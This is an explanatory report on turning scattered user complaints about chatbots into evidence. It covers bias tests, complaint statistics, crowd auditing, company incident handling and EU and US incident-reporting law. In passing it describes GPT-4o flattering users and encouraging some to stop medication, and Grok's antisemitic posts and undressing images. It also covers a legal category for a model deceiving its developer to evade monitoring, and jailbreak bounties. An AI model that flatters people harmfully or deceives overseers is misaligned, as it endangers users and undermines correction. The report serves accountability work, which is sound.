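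OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in the autumn of 2025, which Hall attributes to pressure from policymakers and the public. OpenAI's test, as Timoneda describes it, uses about 500 prompts and words its questions with five different political slants to see whether the slant of a question affects the answer. A grader then checks the answers for five kinds of bias. Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts that ask for opposing positions, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, to check whether the model argues both sides with equal care.

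Tests like these correct some of the distortions in public complaints. The company asks the same number of questions from each side, so the results don't depend on which side is angrier that month, and it can repeat the test after every update. Anthropic also published its method for others to use, and its report on Claude Opus 4.5 includes results for even-handedness and how often the model refuses.

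Hall mainly objects that both companies use their own models as graders, because a model may not detect a slant it shares. He and his colleagues found that language models' ratings of bias often differ from ordinary Americans' ratings. Hall, who is a paid adviser to Meta on other matters, wants companies to use public ratings and outside testers as well. His own method needs thousands of people, so it is too expensive to run often.

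*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to worry about AI graders in particular. The models studied often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19.2 per cent of far-left content but only 2 per cent of far-right content. A developer who trained a chatbot to satisfy a grader that made these errors could push neutral answers to the right while believing that this removed bias.

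The companies' tests also vary the politics of the question but not of the person asking, and each conversation is a single question and answer. They would miss a chatbot that picks up someone's views in small talk and adjusts its answers several turns later, as Timoneda found GPT doing on abortion. They would also have missed the change between the two versions of Grok, because its average position stayed flat while its treatment of liberals and conservatives diverged.

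The *Washington Post* test provides independent evidence on newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 offered only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, the highest figure of the six. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43 per cent and gave both sides in the rest. These figures don't directly contradict the companies' results, because the newspaper counted one-sided answers and the companies measure several other things. But they are hard to reconcile with a claim that the problem is solved, and the Trump administration's campaign evidently had not solved it.

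Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the newspaper's test, presenting both sides in 93 per cent of its answers. It was also the only chatbot to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer new territory, which it said could strengthen the economy. The test counts that answer as a success because it presents both sides.

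## How can scattered complaints be turned into evidence?

A set of complaints is good evidence of a fault only if a fault explains the complaints better than chance, rising expectations or an organised campaign would. To judge this, investigators need something to compare the complaints with, such as an unchanged version of the chatbot, the usual number of complaints on the same subject, or the complaining group's share of all users. Researchers have methods for all three comparisons, but they have tried them mainly on students, paid volunteers and old records.

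### When users get stricter and the model stays the same

Companies rarely publish investigations that found nothing wrong, so the best evidence on false alarms comes from the voting site Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena). Visitors can pick the better of two answers or vote that both are bad.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that drew at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent taken together.

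Throughout 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often as before, so they could still tell a good answer from a poor one. But more and more voters rejected both answers. Individual voters grew harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher in their first vote than newcomers in 2023, probably because they had already used better chatbots elsewhere.

The models on the site got much better over the same period. Chen and colleagues calculate that an average model from August 2024 would score about 78 per cent against an average one from May 2023. Yet voters rated both answers as bad in 20.6 per cent of all votes in the final month, compared with 19.4 per cent in the first.

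Harder questions do not seem to explain the rise. It also appeared with easy, single-question English prompts, at 1.30 points a month, and adjusting for language, subject and difficulty made little difference. The public data do not include the text of the prompts, so what people asked may have changed in some subtler way. The researchers also tracked voters by internet address, which several people may share, and visitors to a testing site are not typical customers. Still, the researchers analysed the votes in 28 ways and found a rise every time.

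A company that sees dissatisfaction rising therefore can't conclude that its product is getting worse. It could keep an old version running and ask people to compare it with the current one without telling them which is which. Chen and colleagues tested a similar correction, which measures the monthly rise in dissatisfaction with other models and subtracts it from each model's own results. This cut the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A real decline in one model would still show after the subtraction, because the other models would not share it.

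Rising expectations had a gradual effect in this study, less than a tenth of a point a day, so they can't explain why GPT-4o users suddenly began complaining about flattery over one weekend in April 2025.

### Other reasons for a false alarm

Chance alone can convince thousands of people that a chatbot broke overnight. Suppose it answers one question in ten badly, and a million people each ask it five questions a day. Over any two days, about 5,000 of them will get five good answers on the first day and at least three bad ones on the second. If a few dozen of those people post about it, they will find each other and reasonably think they have confirmed a fault.

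People also change how they use a chatbot. They may give it harder work, rewrite their standing instructions, or keep one conversation going for longer. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that accuracy fell within the first 20 turns even when the tasks did not get harder. The replies stayed coherent and became more alike, so automatic measures of quality did not fall with accuracy. Someone who switches from opening a new chat for every question to keeping one long chat could therefore get worse answers from the same model.

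Some complaints may be invented. Anyone can edit the text of a web page in an ordinary browser and take a screenshot. A link to the conversation on the chatbot company's own site is harder to fake, and it shows what the user wrote before the chatbot's reply.

An engineer who has the conversation behind a complaint can run the same prompt on the old and new versions of the system, but one run of each proves little. If bad answers rose from 10 to 15 per cent, the engineer would need about 700 runs on each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A company can do that in minutes, but a user who no longer has access to the old version can't.

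### Five extra complaints among 400

A company also needs to notice which complaints are worth investigating. Suppose a chatbot draws a known, steady average of 400 complaints a day. If people complain independently of one another, the daily total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 20 (the square root of 400). If a new fault adds five complaints a day, nobody will see anything odd in a total of 405.

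Over time the extra complaints outgrow the random variation. After *n* days the fault has added 5*n* complaints, while the standard deviation of the running total is 20√*n*. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the excess reaches three standard deviations:

5*n* = 3 × 20√*n*, so √*n* = 12 and *n* = 144 days

Now suppose somebody sorts the complaints into 100 equally common topics, and all the new ones belong to the same topic. That topic normally gets four complaints a day, with a standard deviation of 2:

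5*n* = 3 × 2√*n*, so √*n* = 1.2 and *n* = 1.44, or about two days

In general, the wait is nine times the normal daily number of complaints divided by the square of the extra daily number. The table applies this rule to two more cases. In the last row, careless sorting puts two in five complaints about the topic elsewhere and 1 per cent of all other complaints under the topic by mistake.

| | Normal complaints a day | Extra complaints a day | Days until the alarm |
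|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints together | 400 | 5 | 144 |
| Twice as many people complain | 800 | 10 | 72 |
| Accurate sorting into 100 topics | 4 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Careless sorting into 100 topics | 6.4 | 3 | 6.4 |

Doubling the number of complaints only halves the wait, while even careless sorting shortens it by more than 95 per cent. A company would therefore gain far more from sorting the complaints it already has than from persuading more people to complain.

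The two-day figure is approximate because the three-standard-deviation rule is based on a bell curve, which fits small counts poorly. The topic would normally get eight complaints in two days, and the rule would raise an alarm at 17. A topic reaches 17 by chance about once in 270 two-day periods, rather than once in 740 as the bell curve implies. With 100 topics to watch, that means a false alarm roughly every five days. Waiting a third day and requiring 27 complaints would reduce this to one false alarm in about seven months, and would still give an even chance of catching the fault by then.

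The calculation also assumes a steady rate of unrelated complaints, which few companies have. An outage, a price rise or a news story can add hundreds of complaints in a day, and Anthropic had trouble telling the early reports about Claude Code in 2026 from normal variation in feedback. Over 144 days, a 1.25 per cent rise in unrelated complaints would add the same five complaints a day as the fault. Sorting complaints by topic helps here too, because the same rise would add only one complaint every 20 days to a topic that normally gets four a day.

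A new kind of fault may not fit any existing topic. If it drew five complaints a day, spread evenly over five topics, the alarm for each topic would take 36 days to go off. Software therefore has to group similar complaints, as Rowe and colleagues did with Reddit posts, instead of only sorting them into a fixed list of topics.

Tracking the number of complaints on a topic is also safer than tracking its share of the total. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) studied failures that users of open-source models reported. Between versions of one series, crashes fell from 81.3 to 61.8 per cent of the reports, while wrong behaviour rose from 14.0 to 29.4 per cent. Developers had fixed many of the basic problems and users had moved on to subtler ones, but someone who saw only the rise in wrong behaviour might think the software had deteriorated.

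### Aggregated individual reporting

A company could do this sorting privately with the complaints it happens to receive. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose a permanent system designed for the purpose. People who use a particular AI system, or are affected by it, report their bad experiences. An administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the AI system behaves, and acts when certain patterns appear.

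For ChatGPT, a report might be a transcript with the user's comments. If many reports showed a new model flattering people dangerously, OpenAI would return to the old one and investigate why its tests had missed the problem. Much the same happened in April 2025, but OpenAI's response then depended on posts that spread by chance.

Dai and colleagues suspect that likes and reposts on X aggregated the complaints about ChatGPT's flattery by showing that many people had seen and disliked it. The flattery was also funny and easy to illustrate. Around the same time, Reddit users were describing relatives and partners who had developed spiritual delusions while talking to ChatGPT. Some of these cases had gone on for weeks, but they came across as separate personal stories, and OpenAI announced no comparable action. This problem was also harder to fix because no rollback would cure it, so the difference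 between X and Reddit may explain only part of why OpenAI responded differently.

Three kinds of organisation could run such a system. The developer knows when it changed the product and can fix it, but may ignore awkward findings or keep them to itself. A business customer could collect reports on a tool it uses. For example, a hospital might find that its software for writing up appointments often makes mistakes about pregnancy complications, and tell its doctors to stop using it for those visits. An outside body, such as a regulator or a campaign group, can apply legal or public pressure but knows little beyond what the reports contain. It also needs lasting funding, and several earlier projects of this kind have closed.

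Existing schemes only partly turn complaints into evidence. Incident databases draw on news about all kinds of AI systems, so they are little help in judging how often one product fails. Bug bounties pay people for finding faults, and flaw disclosure gives outsiders a set procedure for reporting them, but in both cases the company usually deals with each report separately. Anthropic's Clio software groups Claude conversations by subject and can reveal unexpected uses, but it covers conversations in general, not just those in which a user thought something had gone wrong.

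When nobody combines complaints, the patterns across them can go unaddressed. The American consumer finance regulator, for example, publishes complaints about banks and passes each one to the bank concerned, which has to reply. The customer gets an answer, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns across the database, although academics have identified several.

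Combining reports does not always lead to change. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately to blame and that people who did not speak English had the worst experience. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its software as a result. A similar project on ride-hailing drivers' pay did influence legislation. As of June 2025, Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

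### The precedent of vaccine side effects

The main working model for turning scattered complaints into evidence is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two American health agencies run. Patients can report any health problem that follows a vaccination, while manufacturers and health professionals must report some of them. Each report identifies the vaccine and its batch, the problem, and the patient's age and sex. Staff look for problems that are reported more often than expected after a particular vaccine. Drug regulators collect reports of side effects in a similar way.

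A single report of illness after a vaccination proves little, because the timing may be a coincidence. Even an unusual number of reports is only a reason to investigate. In early 2021, doctors began to publish cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in people who had received a COVID-19 vaccine. Only later analysis of the combined reports showed that the risk was concentrated in young men.

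Many cases of any side effect never reach such a system, because the patient doesn't connect the illness with the vaccine or doesn't bother to report it. Publicity has the opposite effect, as it prompts patients and doctors to look for a particular problem. In this invented example, young men face exactly the same risk as everyone else:

| | Young men | Everyone else | Young men's share |
|---|---|---|---|
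| People vaccinated | 1,000,000 | 9,000,000 | 10% |
| Actual cases | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Reports, if 1 case in 10 leads to one | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Reports, if publicity raises this to 3 in 10 for young men only | 30 | 90 | 25% |

Under-reporting hides nine-tenths of the cases, but it does not distort the comparison as long as it affects both groups equally. The publicity, however, makes young men seem to be at special risk when they are not, because they now account for 25 per cent of the reports but only 10 per cent of the people vaccinated.

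A week of headlines about ChatGPT's flattery could prompt users to search their old chats for examples. The dates of the reported chats would help show whether this had happened. If they are spread over many months, that suggests publicity prompted the reports, but if they all follow one update, that suggests the update changed ChatGPT's behavior.

Chatbots are a harder case than vaccines in other ways. A batch of vaccine stays the same, whereas a company can change a chatbot several times in a month. Health agencies know roughly how many people of each age have had a vaccine, but outsiders don't know how many people asked ChatGPT for medical advice in Spanish. And a doctor can diagnose myocarditis, while two readers of the same conversation may disagree about whether the chatbot did anything wrong.

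### Finding out who comes off worst

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical method for finding groups that a system harms more often than others, and tests it on data from VAERS. The method compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the people exposed. As an invented example, suppose men aged 18 to 29 make up 8 per cent of the people vaccinated but account for 30 per cent of the reports. Their share of the reports is 3.75 times what it would be if everyone were equally likely to report.

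Some of that excess may arise because the group is more willing to report. If the group files at most 1.25 times as many reports per actual case as the population does on average, its risk is at least 3.75 ÷ 1.25 = 3 times the average. The administrator can't get the 1.25 figure from the reports alone, and has to assume it or estimate it another way, such as by checking a sample of cases.

Administrators want to know about a problem as soon as possible, so they repeat the test after every report. Repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. One version of the method prevents this by keeping a score that works like the balance of a gambler who starts with £1 and keeps betting that the next report will come from the group.

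Suppose the administrator wants an alarm if the group's share of reports is more than twice its share of the people vaccinated, which in this example means more than 16 per cent. At the highest stake the method allows, a report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.84, and any other report multiplies it by 0.84. If 16 per cent of reports come from the group, the gambler breaks even on average, since 0.16 × 1.84 + 0.84 × 0.84 = 1. If 30 per cent come from the group, the money typically grows by about 6 per cent with each report.

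A group is flagged when the £1 has grown to £290. The researchers were watching 29 groups and accepted a 10 per cent chance of ever flagging any of them wrongly, so they set the threshold at 29 ÷ 0.1 = 290. At 6 per cent growth per report, reaching it takes about 93 reports.

When applied to the real myocarditis reports in the order they arrived, the method flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, between 22 February and 20 April 2021. The exact number and date depended on the version of the test and how large an excess it required. The method flagged boys aged 12 to 17 between 8 May and 6 June, around when the youngest of them became eligible for the vaccine. Dai and colleagues also recovered known cases of discrimination from mortgage data, under several assumptions about who would report.

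The vaccine test was easier in hindsight because the researchers used only reports that mentioned myocarditis, which an administrator in January 2021 would have had no particular reason to select. The method can show who suffers most from a known problem, but someone has to identify the problem first. The fastest version's protection against false alarms is also only approximate when there are few reports. In 100 random orderings of the reports, that version flagged a group within 100 reports every time, while the strictest version did so only about 20 times.

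The method takes longer to detect problems that affect small groups. If the group in the gambling example were a tenth of the size but just as over-represented, it would take about 1,150 reports to trigger the alarm instead of 93. This matters for the Spanish speakers who got worse election answers from chatbots, because they are a minority of users and may also complain less often. The method can allow for a group that reports too much, but it can detect little if a group hardly reports at all.

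### What makes a report useful

All these methods need reports that somebody can sort and check. In *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 45 students at an American university looked for bias in Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions. The WeAudit website let them compare the images from two prompts side by side. They then used a form to report what they had noticed, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a better result would look like.

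The students filed 164 reports, and 74 per cent relied on a comparison. One student thought the pictures of "Pakistani people" looked fine until they appeared next to those of "Indian people", which were much better in quality. Ten people who evaluate AI products for a living found the reports useful. They also wanted users to rate how serious each problem was, and they wanted software to help make sense of large numbers of reports.

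The site pointed students to neglected subjects, but 69 per cent of the tags they used for affected groups still concerned race or gender. A better form makes each report clearer, but it does not necessarily widen the range of faults people look for.

*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar approach to ordinary use of ChatGPT. For two weeks, 26 students used a browser extension to submit conversations along with their purpose, a satisfaction score and a note on how it went. The researchers analysed 194 of the 206 reports. Satisfaction averaged 4.19 out of 5, yet by the students' accounts 23.1 per cent of the conversations had failed in some way. One student rated a long exchange 4 out of 5 but noted that about a tenth of the content was wrong, so a company that saw only the rating would have counted the conversation as a success.

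Conversations failed 30 per cent of the time when the student had to follow up, compared with 12 per cent when the student asked a single question. A company that takes long conversations as a sign of keen users may therefore be counting people struggling to get a usable answer. Students chose which conversations to submit, so the 23.1 per cent failure rate among them is not ChatGPT's general failure rate. Ojewale and colleagues suggest also collecting a random sample of conversations to show how reported conversations differ from the rest. Neither method would catch errors that the students failed to notice.

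### Letting AI help with the reports

AI can make reporting quicker, but it may also lead people to say things they would not have said themselves. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026), Park, Barreto and colleagues asked 71 students to find faults in an AI shopping assistant, for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without. The help consisted of suggested questions, an automatic judgement on the conversation and a draft report. The average share of attempts that succeeded was 14.2 per cent with help and 4.0 per cent without.

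The students decided which attempts succeeded, and the AI's judgements may have influenced them. The component that looked for faults flagged 275 of the 310 assisted attempts, but the students counted only 51 as successful. The students also rated 43 per cent of the assisted attempts as high or critical in severity, compared with 14 per cent of the unassisted ones. Independent experts would have to read the conversations to establish how much of the improvement was real.

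Students submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. One admitted, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". The drafts had a median length of 52 words, compared with 16 for the students' own reports, so they could look more thorough while containing less human judgement. They might also make unrelated complaints sound alike, which would mislead software that groups reports by wording.

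Four AI evaluation specialists tried the system afterwards. They wanted it to save each successful attempt in full so that they could repeat it after a repair and see whether the fault was gone, which would turn a complaint into a permanent test. They also wanted to check the AI helpers regularly, because a change in the number of reported faults might come from the helpers rather than the product.

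### Who decides what comes first?

A company that receives more reports than its staff can handle also has to decide which to examine first, and an obvious way is to let users vote. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with 500 American adults in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*. The researchers had told AI agents to play people of different races, genders and political views, and recorded how the agents' everyday decisions differed. Participants saw two of these differences at a time and chose the one that more urgently needed review, making 8,010 choices in all.

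When different people saw the same pair of cases, they made the same choice 52.9 per cent of the time, barely more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. But their combined choices put 70 of the 306 cases clearly above or below average, compared with about 17 if the choices had been random. People prioritised decisions with serious consequences and cases in which every agent playing a certain group did the same thing.

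The group ranking also reflected the participants' prejudices. In one case, agents playing women were more likely than those playing men to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected to the stereotype, while another thought it realistic and saw nothing to review. Cases about gender ranked lowest overall. One of them, in which every non-binary character insisted on making its own name tag, ranked 276th.

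A related problem arose when 84 paid volunteers checked WeAudit's reports. On average, 80 per cent of the checkers understood why the student considered an image harmful. But in a few cases, most of the checkers did not understand a complaint that all the researchers understood. Deng and colleagues suspect that these students belonged to minorities with few members among the checkers. A company can use a vote to decide what to look at first, but it should not close a report because most people fail to understand it.

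### What nobody has tried at full size

None of these trials ran at the scale of a service like ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If one in 10,000 of those users filed a report each week, the service would receive 50,000 a week, about 300 times as many as WeAudit received in its whole study. Software would have to do nearly all the sorting, and the trials do not show how well it would recognise a new fault among so many reports. The trials also did not have to cope with organised groups trying to mislead the system, or with participants who lost interest after a few months.

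It is also unclear how many ordinary users would fill in a form, because the students in these studies took part through their courses and the American adults were paid. People who find a reporting button on their own may use it less, or mostly to complain about prices and refusals.

A company could measure how often users notice and report one kind of fault by planting a harmless example. It might have the chatbot ignore a requested format in a known number of conversations, then count how many users report it and measure how long the system takes to raise an alarm. It could not responsibly plant more serious faults, so this method would not measure how often people notice and report those.

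## Do AI companies treat public complaints as incident reports?

AI companies have investigated a few famous complaints thoroughly, but none of the largest companies has shown that it does so routinely. An incident report is a record of a harmful event or near miss that someone has a duty to log, rank by severity, investigate and close. A Reddit post becomes an incident report only if an employee reads it, opens a record and has to account for what happens next. Rules in the EU and California now require companies to report some serious harms, but most of the faults users have exposed would fall below the reporting thresholds.

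### Five tests of incident handling

A company treats a complaint as an incident report if it logs the complaint, ranks it by severity, traces it to a cause, answers the people who complained and publishes what it found. The table applies these tests to four companies, using their public statements and the cases in earlier sections.

| | Logs it? | Ranks it? | Traces the cause? | Answers? | Publishes? |
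|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monitors feedback; records of single complaints unknown | Unknown | Yes, for GPT-4o's flattery (2025) | In public; individual replies unknown | Yes, for the flattery |
| Anthropic | Collects feedback in the product; records of single complaints unknown | Unknown | Yes, for Claude's faults of 2025 and 2026 | In public, in 2026 after weeks; individual replies unknown | Yes, for both |
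| xAI | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, for Grok's antisemitic posts (2025) | In public; individual replies unknown | Yes, for the antisemitic posts; for the undressing, X announced restrictions |
| Google | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, for Gemini's pictures of people (2024) | In public; individual replies unknown | Yes, for the pictures |

Every company has traced, answered and published at least one case, but outsiders can't tell how any of them logs or ranks complaints. The known cases are also the ones each company had the most reason to explain. A company could handle a widely publicized scandal well and still discard a serious complaint from only one person.

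Anthropic did the most to make amends to its customers. After the Claude Code complaints of 2026, it reset usage limits for all subscribers and promised to explain its product decisions through a new account on X and threads on GitHub. After the flattery episode, OpenAI mainly promised to change its pre-release process. It would treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, test some updates with volunteers first, and list known limitations when announcing an update. These reforms are useful, but they don't establish how OpenAI will handle the next complaint.

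Some investigations leave little public record. In March 2026, X was urgently investigating racist and hateful posts by Grok, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts*, but the entry does not report what X found.

Broader surveys also suggest that incident reporting is rare. CalMatters (2025) cites a Stanford University study of 13 AI companies that found only three regularly carried out incident reports. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, found a lack of "independent, verifiable" incident reporting for commercial chatbots. It also concluded that voluntary commitments had done little to prevent harm from social media. Some companies may keep good internal records, but outsiders cannot check them.

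### The channels open to users

The feedback buttons under an answer are the easiest way to report a problem, but users normally get no reply and can't see whether anyone read the complaint. Customer support replies but deals mainly with accounts and payments.

Bug bounties have a clearer procedure. Someone receives the report, judges how serious it is and tells the finder the result. But these schemes grew out of computer security, and many exclude the faults that ordinary users notice. When OpenAI opened its bounty in April 2023, it would pay for a flaw that exposed other people's data but not for a harmful answer. It reasoned that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate bugs that an engineer can simply fix, and directed people to a form for reporting them instead. When Google launched a bounty for its AI products in October 2025, it also asked people to report troubling content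 elsewhere, through the product's feedback tool.

Anthropic has paid for reports of some behavioural failures. In August 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many subjects. Companies often revise these schemes, so the current terms may differ. Such a bounty rewards a skilled attacker, not a parent who finds an alarming conversation on a child's phone. It suits a fault that one person can demonstrate on demand, but a single screenshot would not have proved GPT-4o's flattery, which was a tendency across millions of conversations.

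The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires a developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a way for people to contact the developer, but this provision does not require the developer to reply. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations.

### What practitioners said in 2023

In 2023, when chatbots such as ChatGPT were new, Wesley Deng and co-authors studied how companies involve users in looking for harmful AI behaviour. They interviewed industry practitioners who already did this and worked with them on designs for better tools. The practitioners had trouble finding and rewarding suitable users, guiding their search, and turning their reports into something a product team could act on. They also faced obstacles inside their own organisations.

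The interviews predate most of the cases in this field, so they provide little evidence of how an AI company handles complaints in 2026. But Dai and colleagues, who propose aggregated individual reporting, found the same concerns about interpreting feedback and acting on it in several other studies. A company may therefore collect complaints in good faith and still do nothing with them, because no team is responsible for fixing the problems people report.

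### Flaw disclosure

Shayne Longpre and co-authors argued in 2025 that AI needs the kind of flaw disclosure that software security has had for decades. They proposed a standard form for reporting the system and its version, the fault and the circumstances in which it appeared, the policy it seems to violate, and whom it may affect. With this information, an engineer can try to reproduce the fault without first exchanging several emails with the person who reported it.

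They also wanted legal protection for people who look for faults in good faith. Many companies' terms of service forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, so a researcher who tests them may lose an account or be sued. Under a safe harbour, the company promises not to punish people who follow agreed rules, such as avoiding other users' private data and giving the company time to respond. Their third proposal was a shared system for passing reports on, because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on another's.

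A broad promise of protection could also cover someone who is trying to misuse a model and calls it research. Rules of conduct reduce that risk, though a company still has to judge each person's behaviour. But without any protection, the company hears mainly from people who don't know the terms of service or don't care about them.

The proposal mostly concerns researchers and, as Dai and colleagues point out, mentions reports from non-experts only briefly. It would have helped the person who discovered Grok's hidden instruction about Musk and Trump more than someone with a vague sense that ChatGPT had become too agreeable.

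### What the law counts as an incident

The EU defines incidents most broadly. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. These include a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

A code of practice gives the details. The European Commission considers the code an adequate way to show compliance, but companies may choose another method. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter.

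The code expressly includes public complaints. Under its text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies agree to check "posts on social media", incident databases, research, and reports from the press and the police. They also agree to tell users and other outsiders about direct channels for reporting serious incidents, "if available", so a company can comply with this clause without creating a new channel.

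California and New York have much narrower laws. SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

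A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escapes human control. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definitions. Illinois has also enacted a law on the most powerful models that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

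| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report due | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Clock starts when the company | becomes aware of its model's involvement | discovers the incident | decides that an incident has occurred, or has facts that make this a reasonable belief |
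| Social media | Company reviews posts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Reports from the public | Company tells people about available channels | State must accept them and may review them | State must accept them and may review them |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties apply to new models since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

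The EU dates come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the New York date comes from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The EU code comes close to requiring companies to meet the first three tests of incident handling. A company must document each incident and keep the records for at least five years. Its reporting deadlines depend on the incident's severity. It must also analyse the root cause, including the model's output, the user's input and the safeguards that failed. It must update its report on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. But these reports go to regulators, and nothing in the procedure requires the company to answer the person who complained or to publish what it found.

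What to report is also open to argument. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves unanswered.

California requires much less. A report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model. The public can use the same portal as the companies and, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, can report in confidence. However, state officials must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

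An ordinary user would also struggle to explain why an incident qualifies. To report the fourth kind, for example, the user would need to know that a model had deceived its developer. The channel suits employees and researchers better, and SB 53 separately protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks.

The public will learn little from the reports. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, according to CalMatters. California will publish a summary each year from 2027, but it will not name the models. New York's first annual summary is due in 2028 and will also be anonymized.

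*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported in September that SB 53 had not covered an incident involving OpenAI, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Nine days later, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (LAist, 2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024. In November, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state released its next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight, so it may yet widen its definition of an incident.

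### Would the known cases have been reportable?

None of these rules applied when GPT-4o began flattering users in April 2025 or when Grok praised Hitler that July. The next table assumes that all three were in force during both incidents and that both models were large enough to be covered. The verdicts are interpretations of the rules' wording, not rulings by a regulator or court.

| Case | EU code | California and New York |
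|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Only if the company learned of serious harm to somebody | No |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Arguable, as a breach of fundamental rights obligations | No |
| Grok's undressing of people in photographs, winter 2025–26 | Probably, within 15 days | No |
| Death of Adam Raine, April 2025, if his parents' account is right | Yes, within 10 days of OpenAI suspecting a link | Probably not |
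| Claude's loss of quality, 2025 and 2026 | No | No |

Dai and colleagues recall that the flattering April version encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. If one of them had become seriously ill and OpenAI had learned of it, the code would have required the company to report it within 15 days. Without a known victim, the episode would not have qualified as a serious incident, however many people received the same advice.

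The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. But it asks for data on near misses only in a report on a serious incident that they may help explain, so a near miss can go unreported if no serious incident follows.

OpenAI denies responsibility for the death of Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents sued the company. Disputing the cause would not necessarily excuse it from reporting under the EU code, which covers a death that a company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" its model caused. In California and New York, a single death counts as an incident only if it follows theft of or tampering with the model's weights, or loss of control of the model. Neither law's definitions include "loss of control", but the phrase would be an odd description of a chatbot talking to a user as its design allows.

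Digitally undressing people in photographs probably meets the EU test, because EU law protects privacy and personal data as fundamental rights. The code also lists non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material among the risks that companies should consider. X introduced its restrictions in January 2026, after the duty to report had begun for new models but before the Commission could enforce it. Incident reports go to the authorities, so outsiders can't easily check whether xAI filed one. The state laws would not apply, however many people were hurt, because none of the three kinds of conduct in their definition of catastrophic risk includes making sexual images of strangers.

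The state laws are meant for disasters and are reasonably drafted for that purpose. A state office that received a report about every flattering answer would have less time to deal with a stolen model. But a company can obey these laws fully and still have no procedure for most of the harms that users report.

### When the clock starts

All three deadlines depend on what the company knows, which gives a careless company an advantage. Suppose a chatbot's advice puts a man in hospital on 1 March, and his sister posts the conversation on 5 March. An employee first reads the post on 20 April and suspects the chatbot's advice was to blame. Under the EU code, the 15 days run from 20 April, so the report is due on 5 May, two months after the sister's post. If an employee had read the post on the day it appeared, the report would have been due on 20 March.

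The instruction to review social media is meant to prevent that. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains the Commission's view that early signs of an incident are often scattered and easily lost by the time a company learns of it, so companies need to collect them in advance. The code doesn't specify how many posts a company should read, in which languages or how quickly. A company that searches only English posts for its own name would miss many important complaints.

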